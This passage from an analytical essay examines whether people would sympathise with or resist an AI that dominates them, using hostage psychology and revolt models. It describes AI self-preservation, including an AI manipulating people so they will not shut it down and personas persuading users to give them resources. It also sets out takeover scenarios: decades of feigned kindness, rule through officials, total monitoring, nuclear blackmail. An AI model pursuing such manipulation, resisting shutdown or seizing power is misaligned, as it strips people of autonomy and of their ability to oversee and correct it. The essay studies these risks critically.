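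The kindness might also be a deliberate strategy. Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, imagines a hostile AI that spends decades earning trust and making itself indispensable before it dominates people openly. Until then, people's lives could be just like those in the pleasant stage of gradual disempowerment. The research on intermittent rewards suggests that their affection for the AI might not last long once it turned cruel, because they would notice the change almost at once after decades of steady kindness.

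### Rule through human officials

An AI could also hold power while people still appeared to be in charge. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who officially make the decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. Automated police and armies would remove a check on governments, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises a related danger, in which people control a very capable AI and use it to manipulate populations into willingly accepting them as leaders. Humans would still rule, so any resulting loyalty would be to those leaders, and the public might not know that the AI was involved.

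If the AI itself held the power, most people would deal mainly with officials, and the evidence from human governments would apply fairly directly. Some people would believe in the system, and others would pretend to. Their feelings about the AI would depend on whom they blamed when things went wrong. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a "legitimacy paradox" in which an AI system's decisions look objective and people trust them most in matters too complicated for anyone to check. Citizens might then blame a corrupt minister and trust the AI behind him, much as Russian peasants who defied local officials appealed to the tsar. The Alibaba warehouse workers who thought an algorithm fairer than a human supervisor suggest how such trust could begin, though people can trust a procedure without caring what happens to the system that runs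 it.

The officials themselves would be more likely to identify with the AI. They would work with it every day, owe their positions to it and hear its account of each crisis before anyone else's. They would also have salaries to protect, so identification would be hard to distinguish from self-interest. Many people could be in this position, since Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AI systems working alone.

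### How an AI ruler could win more sympathy than a human one

An AI system could talk to each of millions of people every day, remember their children's names and help with their particular troubles, which no human dictator can do. This kind of personal contact seems to have helped the hijackers win over some of the TWA passengers.

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an online essay, describes how an AI might use this ability. Its imaginary AI can run only in one large data centre and is too weak to take power by force, so it tries to make as many people as possible unwilling to shut it down. It puts several messages into the same material: a religion for the most devoted followers, a promising economic partnership for more practical people, and, for the most sceptical, "You can't win—so help us and join the ride".

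The essay's author is "very uncertain" about the scenario, which requires AI to remain moderately capable for a long time and a single system to be well ahead of its rivals. The essay also claims, without offering data, that perhaps 25 to 30 per cent of the public will readily adopt fanatical new beliefs. Its most useful idea is that one movement could contain devoted followers who have converted, practical ones who hope to gain something, and sceptics who have given up.

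An AI could also control what people learn. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture shapes the values by which people govern the economy and the state, so misaligned culture would go on to distort politics as well. An AI that supplied most lessons, news and conversation could do more than a censor who bans books, because it could stop certain questions from occurring to anyone. Belief would then spread more easily in the way Timur Kuran described, as children grow up without hearing the case against a government. Experience could still contradict the official story. One young man in the LRA stopped believing in Joseph Kony when he saw that Kony's predictions were false.

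Monitoring might do more than censorship. *Thought Provokers* quotes James C. Scott's view that subordinate people speak most freely in places their rulers can't easily reach and among close confidants who share their experience of domination. An AI could remove the first condition by listening everywhere and the second by becoming people's confidant. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and stop it before it begins.

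The outburst of criticism in China in 1957 suggests that people can keep many of their doubts through years of close supervision. Total monitoring would make those doubts almost impossible to detect, because people who believe they are always watched would give observers no unguarded behaviour to examine.

### Why an AI ruler might win less sympathy

In the vault in Stockholm, the captors and hostages were hungry together and feared the same tear gas. An AI spread over many data centres would not share its subjects' dangers, but an attempt to shut it down could create a shared one. People who relied on the AI for food or company could then feel that they and the AI had the same enemy. Some of GPT-4o's users already felt this way when OpenAI decided to withdraw it.

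Captives also responded to mercy they could see. Olsson made a small sacrifice by keeping the smallest piece of pear for himself. An AI that fed a whole city would not go hungry to do it, and people might come to take its help for granted. It could stage mercy by threatening a punishment and then relenting, but if it did this to millions of people, they might compare their experiences and notice the pattern.

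The lack of a face seems a smaller obstacle, because people can love a being they have never seen. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) compares a superintelligence with God, and cites research in which people who thought about AI in relation to God tended to view it more positively. Chatbot users have also fallen in love with characters who existed only as text. Sparrow, however, doubts that staring into an AI's security cameras would reassure anybody, drawing on Pettit's "eyeball test", in which free citizens can look one another in the eye as equals.

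The strongest reason to expect less sympathy is that people under AI dominance would have each other. A hostage may be able to talk only to the gunman and a few other frightened people, whereas billions of people would share the experience of living under the AI. Enslaved Americans held secret meetings and raised families who recognised their owners as oppressors. An AI would have to disrupt such relationships before it became the main influence in people's lives, most likely through monitoring and AI companions. The amount of sympathy could therefore depend heavily on whether people could still talk to each other in private.

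The conclusion that many people would move from compliance to sympathy is therefore too general. That shift is most plausible for children, isolated people and those who work closely with the AI. Under open threat, most adults would probably continue to resent the AI. Under a kind AI, sympathy could be common, but much of it would have other causes.

### Other reasons for taking an AI's side

One essayist, writing partly as an April Fools' joke, imagines an AI that uses nuclear blackmail to make the world produce paperclips. Some people, the "rationalists", help it because they agree that an endless supply of paperclips is worth it. Others, the "believers", prefer staples but love the AI and support whatever it wants. The essay is speculation and gives no evidence of how many people would join either group, but it usefully separates conversion to the AI's goal from sympathy for the AI. Neither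 group needs to have been captive first.

Real people already resemble both groups. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on how such ideas spread, notes that some GPT-4o personas have persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights. If a later version of such a system came to power, some of its supporters would have formed their attachment earlier, while they were free to leave.

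Others side with AI on principle. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a September 2025 symposium in New York for people who hope to build a "worthy successor" to humanity. Its organiser, Dan Faggella, argued that AI might spread consciousness and moral value much further than people could. Staff from several leading AI companies attended, and one researcher cheerfully told the reporter that he would accept human extinction. Most people don't want AI to replace humanity. *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book against building superintelligence, says that people usually just don't want a rogue AI to kill them or their families.

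*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that this outlook spreads partly because it relieves distress. People find it painful to think that AI may make them obsolete, and they want to be on the winning side, so they welcome an ideology that presents their replacement as good. This resembles the findings on restrictions that people think are certain to take effect, except that people would be accepting AI dominance before it existed. But one can find a psychological motive for almost any belief, including opposition to AI. Some of Faggella's guests may have been seeking comfort, while others may have followed an argument to a conclusion that most people find repugnant.

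A person could also decide, after thinking it over, that some domination would be acceptable. Luck asks readers to imagine that humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. A friendly AI that could never act against human interests would have to let this happen, while one that could overrule people would stop it. Luck thinks the second AI is better even though it dominates people, and compares it to a parent whose power over a child is sometimes justified. He is not confident that a real superintelligence would deserve such power.

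Someone who accepted Luck's argument would be giving conditional consent, which she should withdraw if the AI began to act for bad reasons. But the AI might control the information she needed to judge its reasons, and it could ignore her if she withdrew her consent.

Other people might support an AI ruler as a reasonable bargain, because it keeps the peace and pays for their old age, and they expect any alternative to be worse. Luck quotes the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as saying that people will want to be "the family pet and be taken care of all the time". A person who makes this bargain need not be fond of the AI and would presumably leave for a better offer. In practice the bargain would be hard to distinguish from compliance, because a person who can't refuse has no way to show that she would have agreed anyway.

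To find out how much sympathy an AI's domination had caused, researchers would need to know how people felt about the AI beforehand, and whether those under more of its power became fonder of it than similar people under less. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how common and how deep people's relationships with AI systems become. They intend this as a measure of human influence, but the records could also show which attachments formed before the AI became dominant.

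### Who would defect and who would help

These differences would matter most if the AI's power faltered, for example through a technical fault or a conflict with another AI system. People who had only complied could then turn against it. Sincere sympathisers might defend it without being ordered to, and a single engineer could undo the work of thousands of rebels by restoring its electricity.

Kuran's model shows how a few sympathisers could also prevent a revolt from spreading. Suppose each of ten people will protest once a certain number of others are protesting, and these numbers are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The first person starts, each new protester brings in the next, and nine of the ten end up protesting. Now suppose that the third person sincerely likes the AI and will never protest. The first two still protest, but the fourth person is waiting for three protesters and sees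 only two, so the revolt stops there. Six people who would have joined stay at home, and to the AI's opponents they look as loyal as the real sympathiser.

Anyone planning to free such a population would need to know how many people sympathised with the AI. Planners who assumed that everyone secretly wanted to be freed might find people defending the AI, and those who took public displays of loyalty at face value might never attempt a rescue. A list experiment could help only if people trusted that the AI could not trace their answers, which would be hard to promise if the AI ran the network that carried the survey.
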